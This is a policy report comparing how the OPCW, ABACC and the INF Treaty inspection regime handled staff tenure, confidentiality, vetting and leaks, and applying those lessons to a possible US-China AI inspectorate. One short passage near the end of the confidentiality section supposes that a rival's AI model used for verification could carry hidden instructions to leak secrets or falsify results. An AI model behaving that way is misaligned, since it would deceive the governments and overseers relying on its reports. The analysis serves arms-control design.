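UNMOVIC's part-time inspectors expected to return to other jobs. The OPCW's inspectors work full-time, but they also have to leave eventually. In 1999, two years after the OPCW began work, its member states decided that it would be a "non-career organisation" whose staff could normally serve for no more than seven years. The limit covers nearly all professional staff, including inspectors, but not language or support staff.

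### Reasons for the limit

The limit's stated aim was to stop the OPCW becoming a career organisation, according to CBW Events, a project that chronicles diplomacy on chemical and biological weapons. Permanent officials can come to know the rules far better than the diplomats who supervise them, and may be hard for governments to replace. A limit also brings in people with recent experience of the chemical industry and regularly opens posts to people from countries that have few nationals on the staff.

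If everyone serves the full term, one post in seven falls vacant each year. Managers can therefore change 43% of the staff in three years without dismissing anyone, which helps when the work changes. The OPCW finished verifying the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles in July 2023, according to its *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 2025–2028* (2025). Policymakers had argued for years about whether the organisation could shrink once that work ended, as the Clingendael Institute's *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (2017) describes.

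The OPCW's roughly 100 inspectors now spend much of their time on the chemical industry. They carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, and the organisation planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, according to the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The OPCW also wants staff who know AI, data science and biochemistry, and regular departures make room for them.

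### The dispute over when the seven years began

Members adopted the limit without deciding when to start counting years of service. By March 2003 they were considering start dates from July 1997 to March 2003. The US ambassador, Eric Javits, warned that the earliest date would seriously disrupt the OPCW's work, sharply raise members' dues and prompt complaints from staff. Javits (2003) argued in *32nd Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that the latest date would only postpone the crisis. He favoured July 1999, with some extensions.

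New organisations face this problem because they hire many people at once. If an inspectorate recruits 100 inspectors in its first year and applies a strict limit, it could lose most of them at once seven years later. The OPCW (2003) therefore chose a gradual transition. It aimed to replace a seventh of the staff covered by the limit each year. The Director-General could extend some contracts, but everyone over the limit had to leave by the end of 2009.

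Members then postponed that deadline twice. The OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2006) moved it to April 2012 as "a one-time measure, which does not set a precedent for the future". The OPCW (2011) used the same words to move it again, to April 2016. The second postponement applied only to work on verifying weapons destruction, and staff kept on under it could serve no more than ten years in total. Members evidently wanted to keep the limit but still needed the people it would have removed.

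### What the limit costs

The seven-year limit means the OPCW must constantly train new inspectors. If it had 100 inspectors and all of them served the full term, it would have to train about 14 new ones a year. It trained 11 in the year to July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and returning inspectors probably made up some of the difference. The IAEA, which has nearly three times as many inspectors, also trained 11 in a recent year.

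Beginners also fill more of the posts. If inspectors need two years before they can work fully independently, they spend 29% of a seven-year term learning the job. At the IAEA, where inspectors seem to stay much longer, the share would be between 8% and 17%.

The direct financial cost of a seven-year limit seems small. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) has the same limit, and its *Staff Tenure Policy* (2021) estimates that allowing longer service would save $4.2 million over ten years on its 111 professional staff. That is 2% of their total cost, or about $3,800 per post per year. For support staff, longer service would cost $2.3 million more over the same period. These estimates include hiring and departure costs but not the value of lost knowledge, which was IRENA's main argument for relaxing the limit.

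The OPCW's losses in expertise are more serious. In July 2025 its Director-General reported that the limit made it hard to keep the right balance of technical specialities and affected training and succession planning. The Director-General had an interest in more freedom over staffing, but the difficulty is plausible. If an inspectorate has four munitions specialists and hired three of them in the same year, it will lose three quarters of that expertise when those three reach the limit together.

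Knowledge of chemical weapons is particularly hard to replace because inspectors now have fewer chances to acquire it. Anyone who joined after July 2023 has never watched a state destroy a declared stockpile. Without exceptions to the limit, the last inspectors who have will leave by the end of July 2030. Some can still learn from the weapons that Japan abandoned in China, of which about 25,000 declared items had yet to be destroyed as of January 2026. Others train with live chemical agents in Slovakia, but a course cannot teach them everything they would learn from months at a destruction plant.

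The limit has probably also made the OPCW's work in Syria harder. Since 2014 the OPCW has identified 26 issues with Syria's declarations, and by March 2026 it had settled only seven. An inspector who began working on them in 2014 would normally have had to leave by 2021. In 2025, under a new Syrian government, OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites that earlier inspectors could not examine. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons programme, and in January 2026 Syria handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. Someone who remembered what the old government had claimed, and how its officials had explained the gaps, would have been very useful then.

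### Extensions and rehiring

The OPCW first let former inspectors return in 2014 and has renewed the permission several times, most recently in November 2024. Under the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2019), the Director-General could rehire former inspectors only after a break in service, and only when no other qualified candidate with relevant experience was available.

In 2023 the ambassadors of New Zealand and Panama led talks on a broader change. Gordon and Ward Neiman (2023) report in *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy to the Twenty-Eighth Session* that most delegations supported modest changes. Delegations converged on a few extensions but could not agree to let former staff other than inspectors return. That November the OPCW adopted only the extensions (OPCW, 2023). In March 2025 it also allowed former staff in general to be rehired (OPCW, 2025).

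| Decision | Who can stay or return | Extra service | Maximum at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Former inspectors, if nobody else suitable is available | Up to three years, once | 20% of inspectors |
| 2023 | Staff whose continued work is needed in exceptional cases | Up to three years, one year at a time | 10 posts |
| 2025 | Former staff who compete with other candidates for selected posts | Seven years, once | 20 posts |

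Under the 2025 rule, former staff should normally wait three years before returning, but the Director-General can waive this requirement to attract more candidates. Rehiring could help preserve weapons expertise, since an inspector hired in July 2023 could leave in 2030, return in 2033 and serve until 2040.

The numbers are small, however. Even if all ten extensions went to inspectors and lasted three years, the OPCW could keep only about three of the 13 inspectors who would reach the limit each year, but inspectors share the extensions with other professional staff. The 20 rehiring posts would bring back about three people a year if each served the full seven years.

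In July 2025 the Director-General reported that rehired inspectors had noticeably improved the organisation's work, mainly by passing on their knowledge. The report gives no figures on how many had returned or how their work compared with that of new recruits. That October the OPCW said it would keep using both extensions and rehiring, and that former staff would help its new Office of Special Missions, which runs the work in Syria. The trial of extensions ended on 30 November 2026, and members are due to review the broader rehiring rule in 2027.

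### Competence before geography

General rehiring failed in 2023 partly because some delegations feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions. Former OPCW staff come disproportionately from well-represented countries, so rehiring them leaves fewer posts for people from other countries.

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in hiring, and requires the OPCW to pay only "due regard" to recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. On a strict reading, geography only decides between equally good candidates. On a looser reading, competence is a minimum standard, and the OPCW could choose a candidate who meets it from a region with few staff over a better candidate from elsewhere.

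Members have tried to pursue both aims. On the day they approved the extensions in 2023, they also established an Action Plan on Geographical Representation. They require the Director-General to report each year on how extensions and rehiring affect the geographical spread of staff. In their 2019 decision on rehiring, they also asked for more training of potential inspectors, including people from countries with little or no chemical industry to declare. Training is slow, but it is the only one of these measures that increases the number of qualified people.

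One OPCW job advertisement, *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*, shows how the aims can conflict. It offered a two-year contract only to former OPCW inspectors, so a chemical engineer from a country that had never had an inspector could not apply. Suppose that engineer met every formal requirement but had never handled a chemical weapon, while a former inspector from a well-represented country had spent years at destruction plants. The former inspector would be the better choice for an urgent mission to Syria. But if the OPCW always made that choice, the engineer's country would never have an inspector with that experience. The 2025 rule is fairer because it lets both apply, though the former inspector would still have a large advantage.

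This conflict would be sharper for an AI inspectorate, since so much of the experience of training frontier models is in two countries. To widen its pool of candidates, the inspectorate could reserve some trainee posts for people from elsewhere and admit them under a lower entry standard, but require everyone to pass the same examination before inspecting.

### Whether a limit would suit AI inspectors

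Short service appears to suit AI inspection. Specialists' knowledge dates quickly, and a fixed limit would bring in people who have worked with current methods and let the inspectorate change its mix of skills as the technology changed. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a permanent inspector would deal with the same people for decades and might become too close to them.

But experienced people are scarce, and even someone who has trained large models has to learn what the agreement allows, how to handle evidence and how to recognise a fake record. A short limit would also make inspectors look for their next job sooner, often with the developers they had been inspecting. They would take with them their knowledge of rival companies' secrets and the inspectorate's methods.

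Much depends on the supply of recruits. For example, an inspectorate might have 30 posts for specialists who can reconstruct a training run. Each specialist would do 30% of a fully productive year's work in the first year, while learning the job, and 100% in the second. Their output would then fall by ten percentage points a year as their knowledge becomes outdated.

| | Four-year limit | Seven-year limit |
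|---|---|---|
| Average productivity | 75% | 69% |
| Recruits needed each year to fill 30 posts | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Posts filled if only five recruits are available each year | 20 | 30 |
| Equivalent number of fully productive specialists | 15 | about 21 |

The four-year limit is better when recruits are plentiful, because its specialists are more up to date. If only five people can be recruited each year, the four-year limit leaves ten posts empty, and the seven-year limit gets more work done even though its staff's skills are less current. These figures are invented, but a shortage of recruits seems likely to matter more than outdated skills in an AI inspectorate's first years. Regular retraining would strengthen the case for longer service if inspectors could practise on current systems.

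Rehiring after a break could work better in AI than it does at the OPCW. A chemical weapons inspector who leaves for three years may have no chance to use their expertise, while an AI specialist could spend the time training current models and return with newer skills. But the specialist would probably have spent those years working for a company under inspection. The inspectorate would have to bar returning specialists from inspecting their recent employers, and because there are so few frontier developers, that could rule out much of their work.

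The limit could also vary by job. Specialists in training methods could serve for five to seven years and return after a break, while investigators, interviewers and people who audit chip records could stay longer because their skills go out of date more slowly. The inspectorate would need to write these terms into the first contracts and stagger their end dates. Otherwise it could spend years arguing with its staff about when they have to leave, as the OPCW did.

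## How the OPCW protects company secrets, and whether that would protect AI models

An OPCW inspector who leaves after seven years has seen inside chemical plants in many countries and may go to work for a competitor. The states that signed the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted inspectors to be able to detect a weapons programme without learning how a company makes its products, so they wrote rules for this into the treaty.

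### What happens to a secret in a chemical plant

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the convention, requires inspectors to ask only for what they need. A state can mark any information it supplies as confidential, and the Director-General can do the same if a leak could harm the state or the convention. In its detailed policy, the OPCW (2017) sorts confidential information into three levels.

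| Level | Harm a leak could do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some | General reports on inspection results, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial | Inspection reports, plans for coming inspections, unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly Protected | Serious | Samples, site plans and photographs, process settings, lists of customers and what each one bought |

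Since 2024 staff have marked everything else "OPCW Official", according to Melono's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024).

A document's classification level determines how staff handle it. Staff may read it only if they need it for their work, regardless of seniority. Each job description sets out what its holder may see, and access to Highly Protected material requires written permission case by case. The OPCW records who opened a file and when. It also stores files under codes that hide which plant they describe, as far as inspections allow.

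States get 30 days' notice before any OPCW employee gains access to confidential information about them. The designation procedure serves as this notice for inspectors, and it lets a state reject them. The annex also requires notice for analysts in The Hague, but it does not mention a right to refuse them.

Much of the most sensitive material never reaches OPCW headquarters in The Hague. In most inspections, the plant can keep its process diagrams and site photographs locked up, and inspectors consult them only during the visit.

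Inspected states can also shield things unrelated to chemical weapons, a practice known as managed access. It matters most in a challenge inspection, which one state requests of another at short notice. The convention lets the inspected state cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. The OPCW's policy treats dust and clothing as information, because a sleeve or a filter can carry traces of a product. Inspectors may have to change clothes, clean their instruments or leave their belongings outside, and if nothing else works, they leave the equipment behind.

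These protections could easily become a way to hide weapons, so a state that shields something must still show that it is complying. The state also cannot keep a fact out of the preliminary findings if the inspectors still consider it relevant after consulting the state. If inspectors see an irrelevant secret, they are not allowed to write it down or pass it on, even within the team.

Inspectors cannot be made to forget what they see, so OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The annex's general ban on disclosure has no end date, but it does not stop a former inspector from joining a competitor.

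The penalties for leaking a company's secrets are modest. The OPCW can discipline serving staff, and it can censure former staff, refuse to rehire them and take away financial entitlements, such as those from its provident fund. In serious cases the Director-General can waive a person's immunity so that a national court can try them. The company cannot hold the OPCW liable for the leak.

A Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, four from each of the OPCW's regions, handles disputes over confidentiality between a state and the organisation, or between two states. It first tries to mediate, and it can impose a binding decision only if two states in dispute have agreed to one. A company would have to persuade its government to bring the case. According to the OPCW (2016), nobody had asked the commission to settle a dispute by May 2016, nineteen years after its creation. Melono describes its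 members practising on an invented case in 2024. The lack of disputes is weak evidence that secrets are safe, because a company whose process leaks may never learn how a competitor got it.

### The breach over Douma

The best-documented breach concerned an investigation in Syria, not a company's secrets. In April 2018 the OPCW sent a fact-finding team to investigate an alleged chemical attack in Douma. In its final report, in March 2019, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. Two months later, a website critical of that report published an inspector's own engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found in Douma.

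The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes the conduct of two men it calls Inspector A and Inspector B. Inspector A had played a minor supporting role in an earlier OPCW investigation and had contacted companies about an engineering study without permission. When the team leader told him to stop, he went to university professors and led them to believe that the OPCW had officially engaged them. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but a forensic examination found Highly Protected documents and images on it. He exchanged drafts with them through his personal Gmail account and showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. Inspector B kept discussing confidential material with staff after he had left the organisation.

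Investigators interviewed 29 people but could not establish who had given the assessment to the website. Both men refused to cooperate. Both were former inspectors whom the OPCW had rehired, one after more than ten years away. Rehiring preserves expertise, but it can also bring back people who trust their own judgement over that of their new superiors.

The OPCW called the breaches deliberate and serious, while the two men's Russian and Syrian supporters described the men as whistleblowers. Although the OPCW had hired outside investigators, it was judging a leak that had embarrassed it. Its account of the men's conduct therefore deserves some caution, though the contents of the USB drive are harder to dispute.

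Inspector A had signed a secrecy agreement and knew the rules. These safeguards failed because he could copy files onto a drive and did not accept a decision by his team leader. The OPCW responded by making training compulsory and requiring staff to declare each year that they understand their obligations, which would hardly stop someone who breaks the rules on purpose. An AI inspector who thought managers were wrongly clearing a dangerous model might be tempted to do the same. Technical barriers to copying would help, as would a way for inspectors to put dissenting opinions to the inspectorate's member states without leaking them.

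### The car outside the Marriott

In the same month as the Douma attack, Russian agents tried to get into the OPCW's computer network from outside. DutchNews.nl's *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018) reports that four men arrived in the Netherlands on 10 April on diplomatic passports. They parked a car outside the hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters, with an antenna in the boot pointing at the building. According to The Journal, they were after the wifi system and computer passwords. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*, Dutch military intelligence stopped them on 13 April, with British help, and identified them as a team from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

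Dutch officials said the men had not breached the OPCW's security. Moscow dismissed the accusation as "spy mania". The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England and was about to send its team to Douma, so Russia had at least two reasons to want the OPCW's files. The Dutch said it was unclear whether the operation was connected to the Skripal case.

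The OPCW relied on the intelligence services of its host, the Netherlands, to catch the men. An AI inspectorate would need a host with equally good services, but the United States or China might suspect those services of spying on the inspectorate too. The Dutch worked closely with Britain in this case, and China would be wary of a host with such ties.

An AI inspectorate would also hold more material worth stealing than the OPCW does. If it re-ran training jobs in a data centre that both countries trusted, it would bring together code, and sometimes model weights, from rival developers in both. Baker and colleagues envisage small clusters of chips that both sides can physically secure. Inspectors could wipe these clusters after each check and leave as much material as possible at the developer's site, as the OPCW does with process diagrams.

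### What an AI inspector could take

Inspectors at a chemical plant can often check for a banned substance without learning the company's recipe. AI inspectors would frequently need the secret information itself as evidence. Baker and colleagues write that much of the verification problem is identifying which models, data and code a developer used, and these are what the developer most wants to protect.

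The table compares four protective measures. With an output limited to yes or no, software examines the secret material and inspectors learn only whether it passes a test.

| Secret | Searching inspectors | Allowing only approved equipment | Supervised rooms | Yes-or-no outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Stops most theft | Stops most theft, if nobody has tampered with the equipment | Stop most theft, if the room has no outside connection | Stop it, if the software is secure |
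| Training methods | Finds notes only | Prevents recordings only | Limit what inspectors see | Stop most of it, if both sides agree on the questions |
| Layout of chips and networks | Finds photographs only | Prevents unapproved photographs only | Help if the operator can cover equipment | Help little if inspectors still walk through the site |
| Security weaknesses | Does not help | Prevents unauthorised probing only | Limit what inspectors can test | Help little, because the answer may reveal the weakness |

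Weights are the most valuable of these secrets, but their size makes them relatively easy to guard against a visitor. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and an inspector photographs one screen of 10,000 characters every second, with each character standing for one byte. Copying the model would take more than six years. A thief would need a storage device or a network connection, but guards can search visitors for storage devices and the operator controls the network. The inspectors' own equipment is the weak point, as the suspicions about UNSCOM's cameras suggest. Inspectors could bring several identical instruments, let the state choose some at random to take apart, and leave the ones they use at the site.

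Training methods are much harder to protect. A recipe for mixing training data, or a schedule for how quickly a model adjusts during training, may fit on one page. An inspector skilled enough to reconstruct a training run would understand it at a glance and could write it down from memory after leaving the site. The OPCW's five-year secrecy agreement would probably outlast the value of most such methods, but it would be hard to enforce. If a competitor used the same method, the developer could rarely prove that an inspector had passed it on, because other researchers might have discovered it independently.

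Yes-or-no outputs would help protect the weights of a two-terabyte model, because a thousand answers contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. But even a few answers can reveal a method, since twenty well-chosen questions can single out one setting from about a million possibilities. Both sides would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance, and inspectors could not add new ones during a visit.

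The system also works best when the software finds that a re-run job matches the developer's records. A mismatch may be caused by a hidden training run or an ordinary bug, and someone has to look at the code to find out which, exposing the developer's secrets. The agreement should specify in advance who may look, perhaps two specialists whom the developer's government has already accepted, and what they may write in their report.

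Inspectors who count chips will also see how a developer connects and cools them. Managers can cover some equipment and review photographs before inspectors take them off the site, but an experienced engineer can learn a lot by walking through a building. Checking the chips themselves would expose the chipmaker's secrets. Comparing a scan of a chip with its design files could reveal a hidden function, but Baker and colleagues list how to do this as an open problem. The chipmaker owns those files and may be in a different country from the developer.

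A security weakness may be the most dangerous thing for an inspector to remember. Something as simple as a door that does not lock or a server that runs old software may give an intelligence service a way to reach the weights. Unlike a training method, a weakness loses its value once the operator fixes it, so the agreement should require inspectors to report any weakness to the operator immediately. This protects the site if an honest inspector's notes later leak, but not from an inspector who does not report what they found.

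### Who would vet the inspectors

Governments vet people for sensitive jobs by examining their criminal records, finances and foreign contacts. An international body has no security service to do this. It can check references and qualifications, but it depends on its members for most other checks. The OPCW's annex requires staff of the highest integrity but does not specify who should investigate them.

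An inspector's home state is best placed to vet them, since it holds the records and can question former colleagues. But it can also vouch for its own spy. Clearance by the United States would give China little reason to trust an inspector, and China might even take it as a sign of close ties to American intelligence. A government can also end an inspector's career by withdrawing the clearance, which gives it influence over someone who is supposed to take no instructions from it.

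The inspected state has a stronger motive than the inspector's home state to find spies, and its intelligence files may contain names that the home state would never disclose. However, it knows much less about a foreigner's finances and family, and it could use what it learns to recruit or blackmail the inspector. It could also use the check to exclude the most capable people, as Iran did through the designation process.

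A joint panel could combine both checks. Officials from the United States, China and some third countries would each investigate a candidate and tell the panel only whether they objected. This would keep their sources secret, but the panel could not judge whether an objection was honest.

A second check also excludes more honest candidates than one might expect. In an example with invented numbers, 200 candidates apply, half of them American and half Chinese, and four are spies sent by their own governments. Each government catches half of the other's spies and none of its own, and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest candidates it vets, whichever country they come from. If each government vets only its own citizens, the inspectorate loses about ten honest candidates and catches no spies. If each government also vets the other's citizens, the inspectorate loses about 19 honest candidates and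 catches two of the four spies.

The panel could exclude fewer honest people by applying both checks only to sensitive posts. If 30 of the 200 jobs involve working near model weights or training code, the second check would exclude one or two more honest people instead of nine. Staff in the other 170 jobs could count chips or audit shipping records after a lighter check, provided their passes did not let them into the sensitive areas.

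Two of the four spies in this example would still get through, so the inspectorate would also need procedures that work when an inspector is disloyal. It could require inspectors to work in pairs of different nationalities, so that both would have to cooperate in a theft. It could also make more use of whistleblowers, because an employee who reports a hidden training run already has access to the secrets, and no outsider has to see them. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes that have a narrow scope and don't make reports public.

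Technology could replace some human inspectors. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, saves snapshots of its memory and compares them with the job the developer declared. A protective enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. The snapshots could contain the model's weights, so both sides would have to trust the processor and whoever made it. The processor would still have a considerable advantage over an inspector, because a government can take apart a sample of processors to check them but has no equivalent way to check a person's loyalties.

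Another possibility they raise is to have an AI system that both sides trust run the tests. It could read the training code, report a single result and then lose all record of the code, which solves the problem of inspectors remembering what they read. Current models can probably do much of this work. The bigger difficulty is that the best ones come from the developers under inspection, and neither government could easily rule out that a rival's model had hidden instructions to leak secrets or falsify a result.

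### How much inspectors would add to existing insider risk

Even without inspectors, developers have to guard against spies and thieves among their own employees. For example, an engineer could hide a recording device in an executive conference room and learn about plans and training methods without access to a data centre.

Inspectors would add few people to those a developer already has to worry about. If 2,000 employees can reach valuable secrets and one in 1,000 is a spy, the developer should expect two spies. If 12 inspectors also visit, and each is ten times as likely to be a spy, they add 0.12 to the expected number, an increase of 6%. They would also spend only a few days a year at the site, under escort, while an employee has months to look for an opportunity. However, if one inspector in ten were a spy, the increase would be 60%.

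Most employees know only one company's current secrets, but an inspector who visits five developers could compare them all and tell a government which one had solved a problem that was holding back its own developers. The inspectorate could limit this risk by assigning the specialists who see training code to one or two developers each, though they might then become too friendly with the staff there.

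Police can also arrest an employee on suspicion, whereas an inspector with immunity like that of OPCW staff could not be arrested until the head of the inspectorate waived it. The OPCW considers a waiver only after it has established who was responsible for a serious breach and what damage it caused. By then, an inspector who had secretly recorded a meeting could have left the country with the recording. An AI agreement could keep the immunity, which protects inspectors from invented charges, but let guards hold a suspicious device under joint seal and escort its owner off the site at once.

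## Rivals who inspect each other: Argentina and Brazil, Washington and Moscow

An international inspectorate depends heavily on vetting because its inspectors must be loyal to the organisation. Under mutual inspection, each government sends its own people to the other's sites, and nobody has to believe they are neutral. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants this way since the early 1990s. Washington and Moscow began inspecting each other's missile sites in 1988.

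### An agency with two nationalities

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil each had a nuclear programme that worried the other, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Relations improved after their presidents met in 1985. In July 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to check that both complied.

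Argentina and Brazil have equal shares in running ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency. Each names two of the four members of its governing commission and six of the 12 officials in its secretariat in Rio de Janeiro. An Argentine and a Brazilian swap the posts of secretary and deputy secretary every year. The 12 officials and 11 support staff make up a permanent staff of 23, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

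Argentina and Brazil each nominate people from their nuclear industries to serve as ABACC inspectors. None of them inspects full-time, and the secretariat calls them up for particular missions. Each country's inspectors visit plants in the other country. In 2024 ABACC had 100 inspectors and called up 55 of them.

| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 |
| Inspectors called up to inspect there | 27 Brazilians | 28 Argentines |
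| Inspections and visits to check a plant's design | 91 | 82 |
| Unannounced inspections among these | 2 | 15 |
| Days of inspection work | 156 | 387 |

Argentina and Brazil had equal rights to inspect each other, but their inspectors' workloads differed. Argentine inspectors spent two and a half times as long in Brazil as Brazilian inspectors spent in Argentina, even though Argentina has twice as many facilities. One reason was that the Angra 2 power plant in Brazil moved spent fuel into storage between April and September, which required inspectors to be there almost continuously.

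The 55 inspectors worked 543 days in all, or about ten days each. Their combined time is roughly what ten IAEA inspectors spend in the field in a year. ABACC therefore gets experienced people without paying them a full salary, but they have little time to gain experience as inspectors. The general course that ten new Argentine inspectors took at ABACC in October 2026 lasted five days, compared with six months for the IAEA's introductory course.

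The IAEA inspects the same plants and draws its own conclusions, under an agreement with ABACC and both countries that has been in force since 1994. The two agencies plan their visits together, and ABACC's inspectors coordinate the joint inspections. The agencies also share cameras and measuring equipment. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries in 2024. Sharing saves money, though a faulty camera could mislead both agencies.

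Without the IAEA, other countries would have less reason to trust ABACC's findings, because Argentina and Brazil could agree to overlook each other's violations and no outside inspectors would be there to notice. ABACC concluded that both countries kept their commitments in 2024, which is easier to believe because the IAEA was also inspecting them. ABACC's success is limited evidence about whether hostile states could inspect each other, because Argentina and Brazil had largely settled their rivalry before they created it.

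### The missile factory gates

The United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Each side sent teams to inspect the other's missile bases and could keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories.

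The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters, so the Americans had to make sure that no SS-20 came out disguised as an SS-25. The second stages differed by 20 cm, according to the American inspection agency's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993). Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987.

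Neither side's inspectors could enter the factory they were watching. At Votkinsk, a duty officer and three inspectors were on shift day and night, according to FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. They patrolled the 4.7 km perimeter and watched every truck and railcar that left. With Soviet escorts present, they could measure any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year they could look inside a missile's canister. The team leader wrote a monthly report in English and Russian, which an escort also signed, and each side kept a copy.

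Most of the Americans were civilian contractors. Up to 23 of the 30 worked for Hughes Technical Services as linguists, technicians, medical assistants and cooks. The rest included the officers who led the team and dealt with Soviet officials.

Mutual inspection also obliges a government to host the other side's inspectors. The Pentagon set up the On-Site Inspection Agency both to carry out inspections and to host Soviet inspectors, and early estimates were that it would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. The agency began work in early 1988 and sent out its first inspectors on 1 July, less than six months after President Reagan ordered its creation. It could move that fast because the armed forces already employed the Russian speakers and missile specialists it needed.

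### Inspectors from the intelligence world

Each side could list up to 200 of its own citizens as inspectors for the factory gates and another 200 for visits to bases. The treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by FAS, an American research group, gave the other side 20 days to refuse anyone proposed for the gates. After that, it could have inspectors removed if it determined that they had broken the inspection rules, had ever committed a crime on its territory or had once been expelled. The IAEA's model agreement requires no such grounds. But under the treaty the host itself judged the inspector's conduct, so a government that wanted to remove someone could probably have found a pretext.

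Inspectors had diplomatic immunity, which only their own government could waive. The host could not search their living quarters or papers, but it could examine their equipment on arrival. The equipment stayed in a store that neither side could open alone. Resident inspectors could travel up to 50 km from the factory for leisure, with permission and usually with an escort.

Both governments had to assume that some inspectors would have intelligence backgrounds. Deseret News' *Work done* reports that in 1988 Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah predicted the Soviet inspectors would be trained intelligence agents, and worried about the defence companies within their travel zone. The first two American commanders at Votkinsk had both been military attachés in Moscow, embassy officers who report on the host's armed forces, according to FAS. The FBI chose the inspection agency's deputy director for counterintelligence.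 The first team at Votkinsk also included Scott Ritter, who later proposed UNSCOM's eavesdropping in Iraq.

These backgrounds did less damage than at UNSCOM because nobody had presented the inspectors as neutral. An American colonel at Votkinsk plainly worked for the American government, so the Soviet authorities could plan for whatever he might try and keep him outside the factory. The United States gradually relaxed its own precautions and let Russian inspectors visit Utah's national parks with an escort. When the last Russian inspectors left in May 2001, Hatch praised the inspections.

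### Disputes without a referee

The most serious dispute at Votkinsk concerned an X-ray machine that the Americans had installed to examine missiles inside railcars. In February 1990 Soviet officials raised objections about safety and the storage of the images. On 1 March a missile left the factory and the Americans asked to X-ray it. They kept the railcar in their compound until 9 March, when the Soviets took it away and sent out two more without allowing X-rays. The Americans looked inside the first missile's canister and inspected the other two railcars by hand.

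Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, and after five days the experts agreed on changes to the procedure. The machine was in use by the end of the month. A neutral inspectorate would probably have had to take the dispute to its board first. The two governments could settle it quickly because both wanted the treaty to survive, and because Washington could have obstructed Moscow's inspectors in Utah in return.

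Inspections stopped when this shared interest weakened. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under START, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. Its successor, New START, replaced the resident teams with up to 18 short visits a year. The two countries paused the visits in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them after it invaded Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

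### Whose findings people would believe

A rival has a strong motive to inspect thoroughly, and its government trusts its own experts more than outside experts. But a rival also has a motive to exaggerate. In a hypothetical example, inspectors examine 100 sites, ten of which are breaking the rules.

| | Rival's inspectors | Neutral inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Violations they report, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
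| Honest sites they wrongly accuse, out of 90 | 18 | 2 |
| Share of accusations that are correct | 33% | 75% |
| Share of clean reports that are wrong | 1.4% | 4.3% |

A clean report from a rival is more reassuring than one from a neutral inspector, but a rival's accusation is much less convincing. Mutual inspection therefore suits two governments that mainly want to know whether they can safely keep an agreement. It works badly when one of them has found a violation and needs other countries' support. Requiring both sides to sign the measurements, as at Votkinsk, makes false accusations harder, though the two can still disagree about what the measurements mean.

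Other countries also have to rely on what the two governments choose to tell them. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors visited American missile sites in five West European countries, which had agreed to admit them but had no inspectors of their own. The treaty's inspection protocol barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned without their own government's permission. If an AI agreement between the United States and China covered American companies' data centres abroad, the host countries would likewise have to admit Chinese inspectors without any right to inspect a site in China.

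### American and Chinese inspectors

Several analysts expect the current US-China talks to produce less than an inspection agreement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the two governments should not treat the talks as arms control negotiations, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that both would benefit from sharing advances in testing and safety. If the two governments did want inspections, a bilateral agreement might be the only way to include both. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an international agency of American allies more likely than one that includes China, partly because Washington and its allies fear Chinese espionage. Bilateral inspections would raise much the same fear, since some of the inspectors would work for the Chinese government.

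AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes the boldest version of mutual inspection. American inspectors would work inside Chinese AI companies, and Chinese inspectors inside American ones, with read-only access to staff messages, code and records of what the chips are doing. They could question employees and use AI systems to search the records. This access would let them check compliance with rules that nobody can enforce by counting chips, such as a ban on letting AI systems develop their successors on their own.

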